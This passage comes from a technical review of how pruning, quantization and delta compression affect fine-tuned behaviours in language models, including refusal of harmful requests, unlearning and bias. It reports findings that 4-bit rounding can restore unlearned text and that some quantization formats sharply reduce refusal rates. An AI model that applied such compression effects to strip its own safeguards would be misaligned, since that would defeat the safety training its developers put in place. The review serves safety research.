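Researchers also disagree about the order in which abilities fail. Jin and colleagues found that recalled facts fail early, while von Rad and colleagues found that compression preserves knowledge best. When pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score.

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) agree with Jin and colleagues, concluding in *When Reasoning Meets Compression* that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. A distilled model with 32 billion weights matched one with 70 billion on three reasoning tests, but answered 2.7% of a set of closed-book questions exactly right, against 13.3% for the larger model. The two models belong to different families, so they may also have seen different facts in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues pruned half the weights of the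 larger model, its score on competition mathematics fell by almost two-thirds and its closed-book score by half, a result closer to what von Rad and colleagues saw.

Wang and Bagci offer a way to reconcile some of these results. Studies that find knowledge fragile usually make the model write an answer and accept only an exact match, while studies that find it sturdy usually offer multiple-choice options. Wang and Bagci tested the same questions in several formats. Under random damage, writing the answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, writing it inside a structured data format was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice in a fixed template was 8 times as fragile. When a damaged model failed the template, it could still give the bare answer 69% of the time, which shows that in those cases it had kept the knowledge and lost only the formatting.

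Differences in scoring complicate any comparison between refusal and other abilities. A judge will accept hundreds of different wordings as a refusal, whereas a math problem has one correct answer, so refusal could appear to survive more compression than arithmetic only because its scoring is more forgiving.

### When a damaged model refuses by default

The last step of the argument labels a trained behavior a patch if it fails before general ability. But different general abilities fail at different points, so the label can depend on the benchmark. Suppose that LLaMA-3.1-8B had kept 60% of its refusals after pruning with Wanda. Refusal would then count as a patch when compared with knowledge, which stood at 84%, but not when compared with reasoning, which stood at 40%.

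Knowledge from pretraining can also fail early under compression, just as behaviors that developers add late can. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, recall of facts from pretraining failed at half the sparsity that learning from context could withstand.

A behavior can also appear to survive compression when it has been damaged. If the damage makes a model refuse whenever a request confuses it, the model will still rarely comply with harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and 3 of 100 harmless ones. After pruning, it refuses 97 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. Judged only on harmful requests, its refusal training seems intact, but the model has lost most of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

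The safety score used by von Rad and colleagues partly rewards refusal of any kind. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept about 101% of its safety score, while its reasoning score fell to between 40% and 48% of the original. In Qwen-2.5-7B, safety and reasoning both fell to between 76% and 80%. Across all 17 combinations of model and compression method, the safety score had essentially no relationship to retained performance (a rank correlation of −0.04). Refusal may be far more deeply encoded than reasoning in the LLaMA model, and the two developers' safety training may have reached different depths. However, the LLaMA result could also occur if the pruned model refuses by default.

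### What tolerance of compression does measure

Urdshals and colleagues give compressibility a firmer theoretical basis. They define it as how far a model can be compressed while its loss, its average error in predicting text, stays within a tolerance ε of the original. They relate this to minimum description length, a principle for judging a model by the length of a message that first describes the model and then encodes the data using the model's predictions. A model that still works when its weights are stored at low precision needs a shorter description.

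Their theorem says that, for n independent data points from a source the model can represent exactly, there is a code of this kind whose length exceeds the ideal by

λ log n,

plus smaller terms. The learning coefficient λ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. It describes how fast the region of good weights shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. The volume of that region is roughly proportional to ε^λ. When λ is small, the region shrinks slowly and the weights need little precision.

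With only two weights, the region is easy to picture. Urdshals and colleagues draw landscapes with λ equal to 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The first three rows below are simple formulas with those values. Specifying a good point takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

| Increase in loss | Region within ε | λ | Bits at ε = 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | disk of area πε | 1 | 8 |
| w₁² | strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 | 4 |
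| w₁⁴ | strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 2 |
| (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² | slanted strip of width √(2ε) | 1/2 | 4 |

λ is the same for the second and fourth rows, even though they represent very different ways of storing something. In the second row, only one weight has any effect. In the fourth, both weights do, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

To link λ to quantization, Urdshals and colleagues imagine a grid of allowed weight values with spacing h. In a model with d weights, each cell of the grid has a volume of about h^d. If rounding is to stay within the tolerance, a cell should be no larger than the good region, so h^d can be at most about ε^λ. The number of bits per weight is therefore roughly

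(λ / d) · log₂(1/ε).

This step is less rigorous than the theorem, because a cell can have a small volume and still stick out of the region.

They tested the relationship on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using copies saved at different points in training. For each copy, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 and estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. Over long stretches of training, the required precision rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98), though part of this close fit may come from both quantities rising with training time. The relationship was looser for other kinds of compression, and the pruning curves were too irregular for the comparison. The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. In the formula, such values would imply that a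 model needs less than a millionth of a bit per weight, so the estimates are useful for comparing copies of a model but not as absolute numbers.

The copies became harder to compress as training went on and they learned more. If tolerance of compression measured depth, longer training would be making the model's knowledge shallower. Tolerance more plausibly indicates a simple solution, one that many nearby settings of the weights implement equally well, and a simple solution need not be an integrated one. A model that refuses any request containing a word from a short list follows a simple rule that coarse weights may be enough to implement. A model that weighs the user's likely purpose against the possible harm probably needs finer distinctions, which rounding could blur. Compression might then preserve the cruder policy, although most people would call the other one deeper.

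The theorem also concerns the model's loss averaged over all its text, and refusals are a very small part of that text. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a refusal, and compression raises the loss on those tokens by 5, that adds 0.0005 to the average. This is a thousandth of the tolerance in the Pythia experiments, so a model could lose its refusals completely and still count as intact. The volume law behind λ holds for a broad class of smooth functions, so in principle one could define a separate coefficient for refusal, using only the loss on harmful requests. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that later work could set limits on how far specific abilities can be compressed. Their current framework does not explain what a model gains from fine-tuning, which is where refusal comes from.

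## When rounding erases a fine-tuning change

There are two ways to compress a fine-tuning change. Developers who quantize a chat model round the finished weights:

Q(W_base + ΔW).

Some researchers instead leave the base model at full precision and compress only the change:

W_base + C(ΔW),

where C is the compression method. The same behavior can survive one of these operations and disappear under the other, so anyone who reports that a behavior survived compression has to specify which weights they compressed.

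### One weight at 4 bits and at 8 bits

Quantization in its simplest form rounds each weight w in a block to the nearest multiple of the rounding step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value of any weight in the block. If max|w| is 0.16, the step is 0.16 / 8 = 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.16 / 128 = 0.00125 at 8 bits. The table shows two weights that fine-tuning raises by 0.003 each.

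| Weight before and after fine-tuning | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.043 → 0.046 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.0425 → 0.04625 |
| 0.049 → 0.052 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.04875 → 0.0525 |

Both changes survive at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the change from 0.043 to 0.046 disappears. The change from 0.049 to 0.052 crosses the rounding boundary at 0.05, so the rounded weight jumps by one step of 0.02, almost seven times the original change.

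A change smaller than the rounding step Δ can still make some weights jump to the next rounded value. If the weights lie evenly between boundaries, a change of size δ carries a share δ/Δ of them across one. In the example, that share is 0.003 / 0.02, or 15%. Each of those weights moves by 0.02, so the average change is 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003, the same as fine-tuning produced. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write that a change must exceed Δ to show up after rounding. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, write that any smaller change disappears. Both statements are too strong because they leave out these jumps.

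Rounding keeps the average change but adds noise with a standard deviation of √(δ(Δ − δ)), or about 0.007 per weight, which is more than twice the change itself. Over many weights, however, the noise partly cancels, so even a small change can survive rounding. If a behavior depends on the sum of 10,000 such changes, the total is 30 and the noise is only about 0.7.

Weights do not always lie evenly between boundaries. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on dialogues in a distinctive style and then rounded it to an 8-bit format. Its style score fell from 1.709 to 1.081 out of 2, while its general ability score rose from 1.438 to 1.491. The base model scored 0.215 for style. The researchers then searched for rounding scales that minimized the rounding error. The error shrank by about 40%, but the style score fell as low as 0.260. When they searched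 instead for scales that preserved the sign of each entry in ΔW, the style score returned to 1.718. The same ΔW at the same number of bits could look fragile or robust, depending on how the researchers chose the scales.

Rounding probably erased more of the fine-tuning change because DeepSeek had released the base model's weights in an 8-bit format, which put each weight at the center of a rounding interval. A small change from the center doesn't reach a boundary, so rounding removes nearly all small changes instead of preserving them on average. The scales with the least error may have been those closest to DeepSeek's own.

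Compressing only ΔW makes the step depend on the largest change, not the largest weight. If the largest entry of ΔW in the block is 0.004, the 4-bit step is 0.0005, and a change of 0.003 is preserved exactly. Rounding the whole model to 4 bits erased the same change to the weight that started at 0.043.

Rounding the whole model can also preserve fine-tuning changes better than compressing the changes separately. Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight by 0.02 and another by 0.06. Both changes are whole numbers of rounding steps, so 4-bit rounding of the whole model preserves them. A method that stores only the sign of each change and one average size would turn both into 0.04.

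In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) report this second kind of split for unlearning. They trained an adapter to make an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model forget facts about fictional authors. When they rounded the adapter to 4 bits, the model's accuracy on those facts rose from 0.028 to 0.262 with one unlearning method. When they merged the adapter into the model and rounded everything to 4 bits, the facts did not return. The result needs confirmation, because rounding to 8 bits gave an accuracy of 0.000 for every method, including some that had failed to remove the facts and scored around 0.6 before rounding.

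### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

The best-known examples of rounding undoing a fine-tuning change come from unlearning, where ΔW is the change that stops a model from reproducing text it has learned. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Three use gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign the text a lower probability. The other three use negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO that treats the text as a rejected reply. They tested each approach alone and with each of two added training terms that protect the model's other knowledge.

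Models unlearned with a protective term kept on average 21% of the knowledge that the researchers wanted to remove, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table gives scores for continuing passages from the novels word for word, where higher scores mean closer matches. The last two rows are models unlearned with a term that penalizes changes in their predictions on other text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
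|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, protected | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, protected | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The forgetting persisted at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the model unlearned by gradient ascent recovered 89% of the original model's 4-bit score. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, two more advanced 4-bit methods that use calibration data, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

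The most useful comparison is the model that had never trained on the novels. Its score barely changed at 4 bits, so rounding does not create knowledge of the text. If an unlearned model can recite the novels after rounding, the text must have remained in its weights, which is strong evidence that unlearning only suppressed it. Failure to recite them is much weaker evidence that the text was removed, because knowledge can remain in the weights even if rounding does not expose it.

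Later experiments on the same benchmark have produced different results on how often forgotten text returns. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), one measure of remaining knowledge rose from 0 to 49.17 for protected NPO and from 0 to 71.27 for a variant, SimNPO. For RMU, which alters a model's internal representations, all four measures fell.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep forgetting intact at 4 bits, but its ordinary baselines hardly needed it. After protected gradient ascent, the model scored 0.00 for reciting the novels both before and after 4-bit rounding, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw the score rise from 13.0 to 75.6. Some of the other baselines had forgotten too little for rounding to restore much. The effect therefore depends on how researchers carry out the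 unlearning as well as which method they use.

There is slight evidence that pruning can also erase a fine-tuning change. In a small experiment on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, pruning to 20% sparsity undid about 42% of NPO's forgetting, and 4-bit rounding undid about 22%, measured by the probability the model gave to correct answers. The facts did not reappear in the sample of answers it wrote, and two other unlearning methods were barely affected.

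### Small steps or steep slopes

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to small learning rates, which keep each training step from moving the weights far. The unlearning benchmarks they reviewed use peak rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama 3 8B, because larger steps can damage general ability. The protective terms also discourage large changes. An unlearned model therefore stays so close to the original that 4-bit rounding gives most weights the same values in both models.

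Mishra and Mehreen measured these changes in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. At 4 bits, over 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning. The rounding step in this test was about 0.268, much larger than the 0.05 to 0.1 they describe as typical, so the 99.9% figure is probably higher than block-by-block rounding would produce.

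If this explanation is right, larger changes should survive rounding better. To make larger changes, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate. They limited the damage by updating only the parts of the network most relevant to the text it was meant to forget. This lowered the 4-bit model's score for reciting the novels after protected gradient ascent from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. In one other combination, scores for truthfulness and factual recall dropped almost to zero.

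Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation. They argue that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow region where forgetting works, so that even a small disturbance pushes them out. For a rounding error E, the unlearning loss changes by approximately

gᵀE + ½ EᵀHE,

where g is the slope of the loss at the unlearned weights and H describes its curvature. If either is large, a small error can have a large effect. They plotted the loss around one unlearned model and found that it curved much more sharply for the text to forget than for the text to keep. In their calculation for the news articles, models kept 13% of the original knowledge at full precision and 54% at 4 bits.

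If this explanation is right, a flatter region should help even if the weights move no further. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning, so that training would settle where rounding does little harm. For protected gradient ascent on the novels, this alone reduced the 4-bit recitation score from 75.6 to 6.2. Retained knowledge fell to 32.2, a little lower than with larger steps. They also restricted training to the layers that mattered most for forgetting, which improved the balance between forgetting and retained knowledge.

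Neither fix's success shows which explanation is right. Training on rounded weights rewards changes that survive rounding, so it could work by moving weights across boundaries. Larger steps could lead training to a flatter region. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, found another result that fits both explanations. They ran NPO with several optimizers, the procedures that turn a training signal into weight updates, and the resulting models forgot roughly equally well at full precision. At 4 bits, forgetting survived best with an optimizer that uses only the sign of each update, and worst with one that also uses curvature information. Lang and colleagues conclude that cruder optimizers find regions that are harder to disturb. But an optimizer that uses only signs moves every weight by the full step each time, so it may also make larger changes.

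Scores on the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to spare are more informative. On the news articles, protected gradient ascent had reduced this score from 55.2 to 23.1. After 4-bit rounding it rose to 45.8, close to the original model's 48.2 at 4 bits. NPO without protection had reduced the score to zero, and rounding raised it to 27.9. Erasing much of ΔW should reduce both the forgetting and the damage to other knowledge, as rounding did here, whereas an arbitrary push out of a narrow region would be unlikely to repair that damage. These results favor the small-change explanation for the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

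The two explanations are also related mathematically. Khan and Sohel consider unlearning that raises the loss on forgotten text by M while moving the weights a distance of at most ρ. They show that the slope at the end must be at least

M/ρ − Lρ,

where L limits how quickly the slope can change. When ρ is small, the first term dominates and the slope has to be steep, much as a short path up a high hill has to be steep. Small changes with large effects therefore tend to be both easy to round away and sensitive to other disturbances. A developer who protects general ability by keeping ΔW small may be making the trained behavior more fragile in both ways.

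### Compressing only the change

When researchers leave the base model alone, ΔW can lose most of its detail with little effect on behavior. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, replaced each matrix of fine-tuning changes with

α · Sign(ΔW),

where every entry is +1 or −1 and α is one number for the whole matrix. They first set α to the average size of the changes, which minimizes the squared error. They then adjusted these scales so that the compressed model's outputs matched those of the tuned model on 800 short samples of web text, while the signs stayed fixed.

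They tested 17 fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion weights. Three results for Llama 2 chat models show how much survived. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that a language model grades out of 10.

| Model and test | Base model | Tuned model | One-bit ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, grade-school math | 13.57 | 22.74 | 20.24 |
| 7B, MT-Bench | not reported | 6.56 | 6.47 |
| 70B, truthfulness questions | 44.82 | 52.77 | 51.37 |

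The scales mattered most for the 70B model. Before Liu and colleagues adjusted them, the model scored 41.63 on the truthfulness questions, below its base model, so the signs alone were not enough. The adjustment added only one tuned number per matrix. None of the eight tests in the study measured refusal.

A method called DARE discards even more. It sets a random share p of the entries of ΔW to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, ten changes of 0.003 become, on average, nine zeros and one change of 0.03. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains why the model can still work. The effect of ΔW on the loss is roughly a sum of many small contributions, each the product of a weight's change and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Random deletion removes a share p of this sum and rescaling restores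 it, so the expected loss stays about the same even when DARE drops 90% or 99% of the changes.

Tang and colleagues tested this with a Llama 3 model that scores about 76% on grade-school math. They scaled entries rather than deleting them, multiplying one group by a factor and adjusting the others to compensate. When they chose the group at random, accuracy stayed at 75% to 76%, and it hardly fell when they grouped entries by the sign of the change. But when they grouped them by the sign of the product of change and slope, accuracy fell to zero for most scaling factors. In other tests, the model did well even after they reversed the signs of some randomly chosen changes. They conclude that the changes matter collectively and that the direction of any single one matters little. A large error unrelated to the behavior can therefore do less harm than a much smaller one that lines up with what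 the behavior depends on.

The averaging has limits. In *Dynamic Base Model Shift for Delta Compression*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied DARE to older, smaller language models fine-tuned on eight language tasks. RoBERTa's average score fell from 85.56 to 83.00 with 95% of the changes removed, to 67.85 with 99% removed, and to 44.50 with 99.8% removed. Flan-T5's average fell only from 86.37 to 84.00 with 99.8% removed.

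The effect of compression varied as much between tasks as between models. With 98% of the changes removed, RoBERTa's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 94.04% to 92.20%. Its accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell from 87.20% to 32.20%, about the same as guessing among three answers. Huang and colleagues then moved the base model toward the average of the eight tuned models. This did not help on its own, but when they also tuned two scaling factors for each task, accuracy on the sentence task rose to 75.04%. A score at chance level therefore did not mean that compression had destroyed everything the model had learned about the task.

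Rounding a whole model acts on ΔW rather like DARE, erasing most small changes and making the few that cross a rounding boundary much larger. Mishra and Mehreen found that unlearning changed the weights it moved by about 0.00017 on average. If the weights are evenly distributed, rounding with a step of 0.02 would erase about 99% of those changes, and rounding with their step of 0.268 would erase more than 99.9%. At such rates, DARE works well in some models and fails in others, which may partly explain why forgotten text returns in only some experiments.

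### What a one-bit change leaves open

Liu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning adds less information than pretraining and should therefore be easier to compress. Their results support this, since fifteen of the sixteen bits in each weight's change were nearly dispensable. This agrees with the low task complexity that other researchers have measured for adapting pretrained models. But the behavior may still be well integrated, because even a coarse change spread over every layer can alter how the model uses much of what it learned in pretraining.

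How well ΔW compresses also depends on the form of compression. Liu and colleagues approximated ΔW with low-rank matrices, which describe a change using a small number of directions. At the same storage size as the one-bit version, the 7B chat model scored 11.83 on math, below its base model. The changes from full fine-tuning thus seem to extend over many directions. The 13-parameter experiment suggests that this spread may reflect how ordinary training distributes its updates rather than what the behavior requires, so it may not indicate deep integration.

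Liu and colleagues also compressed the same 7B chat model both ways. Rounding the whole model to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.56 to 5.90. Reducing ΔW to one bit while keeping the base at full precision lowered it only to 6.47. Combining a 4-bit base with a one-bit ΔW gave 6.02, about the same as whole-model rounding. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from errors in the pretrained weights rather than damage to the fine-tuning change.

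A trained behavior that draws on many pretrained abilities is exposed to rounding errors in all the weights behind them. It could therefore degrade before a simple habit whose entries in ΔW are equally robust, which complicates the usual inference that a fragile behavior is shallowly encoded.

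## Refusal after routine quantization and pruning

Researchers have audited many models after routine compression, which doesn't target any particular behavior. If compression robustness measured how deeply refusal is encoded, they should find deeply encoded refusal in roughly the same models, whichever compression method each audit used.

In an early comparison, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) compressed three leading models with five methods and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including stereotyping, toxicity, privacy and ethics. Quantization preserved these better than pruning did. This casts some doubt on the idea that a behavior's survival shows how deeply it is encoded, because a model's training is the same whichever compression method is used. The eight aspects did not include refusal of harmful requests, which later audits measured directly.

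### Different results at the same number of bits

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested quantized copies of two chat models on 1,067 difficult questions. An automated judge, which agreed with human raters 92% of the time, marked each answer safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of answers marked safe.

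| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| 4 bits, QUIK | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| 4 bits, QUIP# | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| 2 bits, AQLM | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| 2 bits, QUIP# | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. If surviving compression showed how deeply a behavior is encoded, the AWQ results would imply that Mistral's safe behavior is slightly deeper than Llama's, while the QUIK results would imply that it is much shallower. The number of bits also predicts the damage poorly, since Llama gave more safe answers at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QUIP#. In a revised version of the study, which covered 66 quantized models and six methods, no method was safest in every case.

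A model can also answer safely without having been trained to refuse. Kharinaev and colleagues chose Mistral as a model without safety training, yet it answered safely 84.8% of the time. In Llama, 2-bit AQLM lowered the rate of safe answers by only 4 points, but it lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge from 73.9% to 59.8%. Refusals may withstand quantization better than the judgment behind them, or the damaged model may refuse more requests of every kind. The audit had no test of harmless requests that could distinguish these possibilities.

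The spread is wider in Kadadekar's 51 versions of six models, none larger than about 7 billion weights. According to an automated judge, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for personal computers, but by up to 56.8 points with AWQ and 51.4 with GPTQ, which also use 4 bits. By a direct count of refusals, Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. If compression robustness measures how deeply a behavior is encoded, the same model's refusal would count as deep or superficial depending on the 4-bit format.

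Rounding may not explain the whole gap. The formats ran in different programs, and both of those Llama versions scored about 8 points higher than the original on similarity to reference texts. Rounding rarely improves a model that much, so something else may have differed, such as how each program formats a request. The refusal rate also depended on how it was measured. For Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, the rates from a search for refusal phrases and from the judge differed by 65 points.

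Kadadekar compared refusal with general quality. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusal rates fell by at least 10 points while quality held steady. If losing a behavior under compression while keeping general quality shows that the behavior was a shallow patch, refusal would count as one in those models. But the tests did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that refuses by default could also produce the steady refusal rate seen in Q4_K_M.

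Kadadekar also looked inside the networks for the reason refusal is fragile. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. The versions that kept refusing showed the same pattern, so it doesn't explain the fragility.

Von Rad and colleagues found a smaller safety gap between two 4-bit quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Both methods kept about 99% or more of the general knowledge score in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. AWQ kept 98% of LLaMA's safety score and 93% of Qwen's, while GPTQ kept 84% and 87%. The ranking of the two models again depends on the method, though Qwen's lead under GPTQ is small. The combined safety score does not show whether responses to harmless requests got worse.

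A low rate of harmful compliance before compression does not guarantee a low rate afterwards. *Q-resafe* reports that, at full precision, Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests and Gemma fulfilled 9.2%. After quantization with AWQ, the Llama versions complied more often than the Gemma versions. The paper attributes this to Gemma's stronger safety before quantization, which is hard to reconcile with Gemma's higher starting rate. Two methods that train the model as part of quantization raised Llama's rate to 16.9% and 18.5%, even when the training text was ordinary chat. These two results are weaker evidence about compression, because fine-tuning alone can weaken refusal.

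Most of these audits cover small chat models. For models that write out their reasoning, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of compression on safety as largely unexplored.

### When light compression increases resistance

Some compressed models resist jailbreaks better than the originals. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) tested 225 malicious tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts. LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna 1.3 became more resistant when the researchers pruned up to 20% of the weights in their attention layers, while Mistral Instruct hardly changed. *Compressed but Compromised* (2025) reports that pruning 10% to 30% of the weights, or quantizing to as few as 4 bits, also increased resistance, but that heavier compression reduced it.

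Pruning may increase resistance to jailbreaks by making the model slightly worse at following them. A jailbreak usually works only if the model can follow an elaborate disguise, such as a role or a fictional setting, so mild damage to that ability would reduce harmful compliance without improving the model's judgment. Deleting weights is unlikely to make earlier training deeper. Kaya's 4-bit model fits this explanation because it resisted more jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests in the same style.

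The rise in refusal also complicates the definition of compression robustness, which counts any change of a stated size. By that definition, LLaMA-2's refusal is less robust than Mistral's because it changed more, even though it improved. If researchers count only losses of refusal, a model that has lost some of its ability to follow instructions can still appear to have deeply trained refusal.

These results seem to contradict Kadadekar's, in which 4-bit models lost many refusals. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since Kadadekar's refusal figures come from plain harmful requests. Damage from compression can make a model worse both at refusing plain requests and at following disguised ones. Refusal would then look shallow when tested with plain requests and deeply encoded when tested with jailbreaks.

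Harsher pruning can also appear to preserve safety better. In von Rad and colleagues' tests at 50% sparsity, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 77% to 78% of its safety score when any of its weights could be set to zero. When two weights in every group of four had to be zero, it kept 89% to 92%, although its reasoning score fell by about half. If the retained safety score measured how deeply safety training is encoded, the more damaged version would have the deeper training.

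### Refusal and incoherence in a vision-language model

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted incoherent replies separately from refusals. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images, on 420 harmful inputs made of text, pictures or both. They pruned the model with Wanda and also quantized it to 4 bits. The last column shows the percentage of coherent replies that were refusals, calculated from the other figures.

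| Version | Refused (%) | Incoherent (%) | Complied (%) | Refused, of coherent replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 | 39.0 |
| 10% pruned | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 | 37.5 |
| 20% pruned | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 | 36.4 |
| 30% pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| 50% pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 | 28.2 |
| 4 bits | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 34.6 |

Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp transition between 30% and 50% sparsity. Over that range, refusal fell by almost 10 points, while incoherent replies rose by 18. Among coherent replies, refusal fell by about 5 points, continuing a decline that began at 10% sparsity, so the transition is mostly a loss of coherence. Harmful compliance fell from 61.0% at full precision to 56.1% at 50% sparsity, which would look like an improvement if it were the only measure.

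If survival showed depth, the steady decline would suggest that refusal here is somewhat weaker than the ability to write coherent text, but not so shallow that it disappears first. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images also fell under compression, though the researchers measured this on other models. The test set pairs each harmful input with a harmless one, but the main refusal results cover only the harmful inputs. Pruning this model to 10% to 30% sparsity made it refuse less, whereas the same sparsity made some text models more resistant to jailbreaks.

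The researchers then tested whether refusal depended on particular parts of the network. They ran the model on a harmful input, replaced one component's activity with its activity on the matching harmless input, and measured how much this shifted the balance between refusing and complying. They then pruned half the weights in each of the 30 components that seemed most important by this measure. Refusal fell to 32.5%, compared with an average of 32.6% when they pruned random sets of 30 components, so the chosen components mattered no more than random ones.

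The connector between the image-processing and language parts had the highest score, yet pruning it alone left refusal at 35.8%. Pruning the 51 components outside the chosen set reduced refusal to 27.7% and made 12.6% of replies incoherent, but these components outnumbered the chosen ones. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a pathway spread over the middle layers. That would make refusal fairly deep by the separability measure. But removing the less important half of a component's weights may leave most of its function intact, so the experiment is only a mild test of whether the chosen components are necessary.

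### Why zeroing and rounding may fail differently

A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. Pruning and rounding change the output in similar-looking ways:

pruned: Wx + Px  
rounded: Wx + Ex

Each entry of the pruning error P is either zero or the negative of the original weight. Each entry of the rounding error E is at most half a rounding step in size, and positive and negative entries are about equally common. Wanda limits the damage by removing the weights with the smallest product of absolute value and typical input size. It does this one layer at a time, so small distortions can add up across the network.

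Elluru and colleagues looked for traces of this difference in the image-processing parts of two smaller models. They compared features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that tend to correspond to something in the input. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the original and pruned models shared 92% of their features, but the directions of those features matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match). After 4-bit rounding, only 76% were shared, but their directions matched better, at 0.73. Pruning also largely preserved the order of importance among minor components, whereas rounding reshuffled it.

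If refusal works the same way, a behavior that relies on precise directions might fail first under pruning, and one that relies on many minor components might fail first under rounding. Behaviors would then fail in a different order under each method, and neither order would be a general ranking of how deeply they are encoded. This is a conjecture, because the features came from questions about color and size, not refusal.

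The size of the error may explain as much as its pattern. Suppose that a layer's weights follow a bell curve and that pruning removes the smallest ones. The squared error, as a share of the layer's total squared weight, is then about:

- 0.4% at 20% sparsity
- 1.5% at 30% sparsity
- 7.1% at 50% sparsity
- 0.9% for 4-bit rounding in blocks of 64 weights

Real weights and Wanda's scoring depart from these assumptions, but the order fits the results for LLaVA. Its refusal rate at 4 bits falls between its rates at 20% and 30% sparsity, and the damage grows most between 30% and 50%, where the error grows almost fivefold. Pruning to 50% therefore disturbs the weights much more than 4-bit rounding does, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the pattern. That would require a matched perturbation, a change of the same size with a different pattern.

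### Bias under pruning

Bias audits test a different kind of restraint, which is whether a model declines to guess about people when it lacks the information. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) used 12,148 questions about people of different ages, genders, races, religions and incomes. The text never gave enough information to answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown." The other choices were a stereotyped answer and a non-stereotyped one. They compared the results with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The table shows the results for three models pruned with Wanda.

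| Model | Perplexity at 0%, 50% and 70% sparsity | Stereotyped answers (%) at 0%, 50% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.9, 13.1, 67.7 | 6.5, 6.5, 33.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4, 4.5, 7.1 | 28.2, 51.9, 40.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4, 5.7, 19.4 | 14.9, 14.4, 38.1 |

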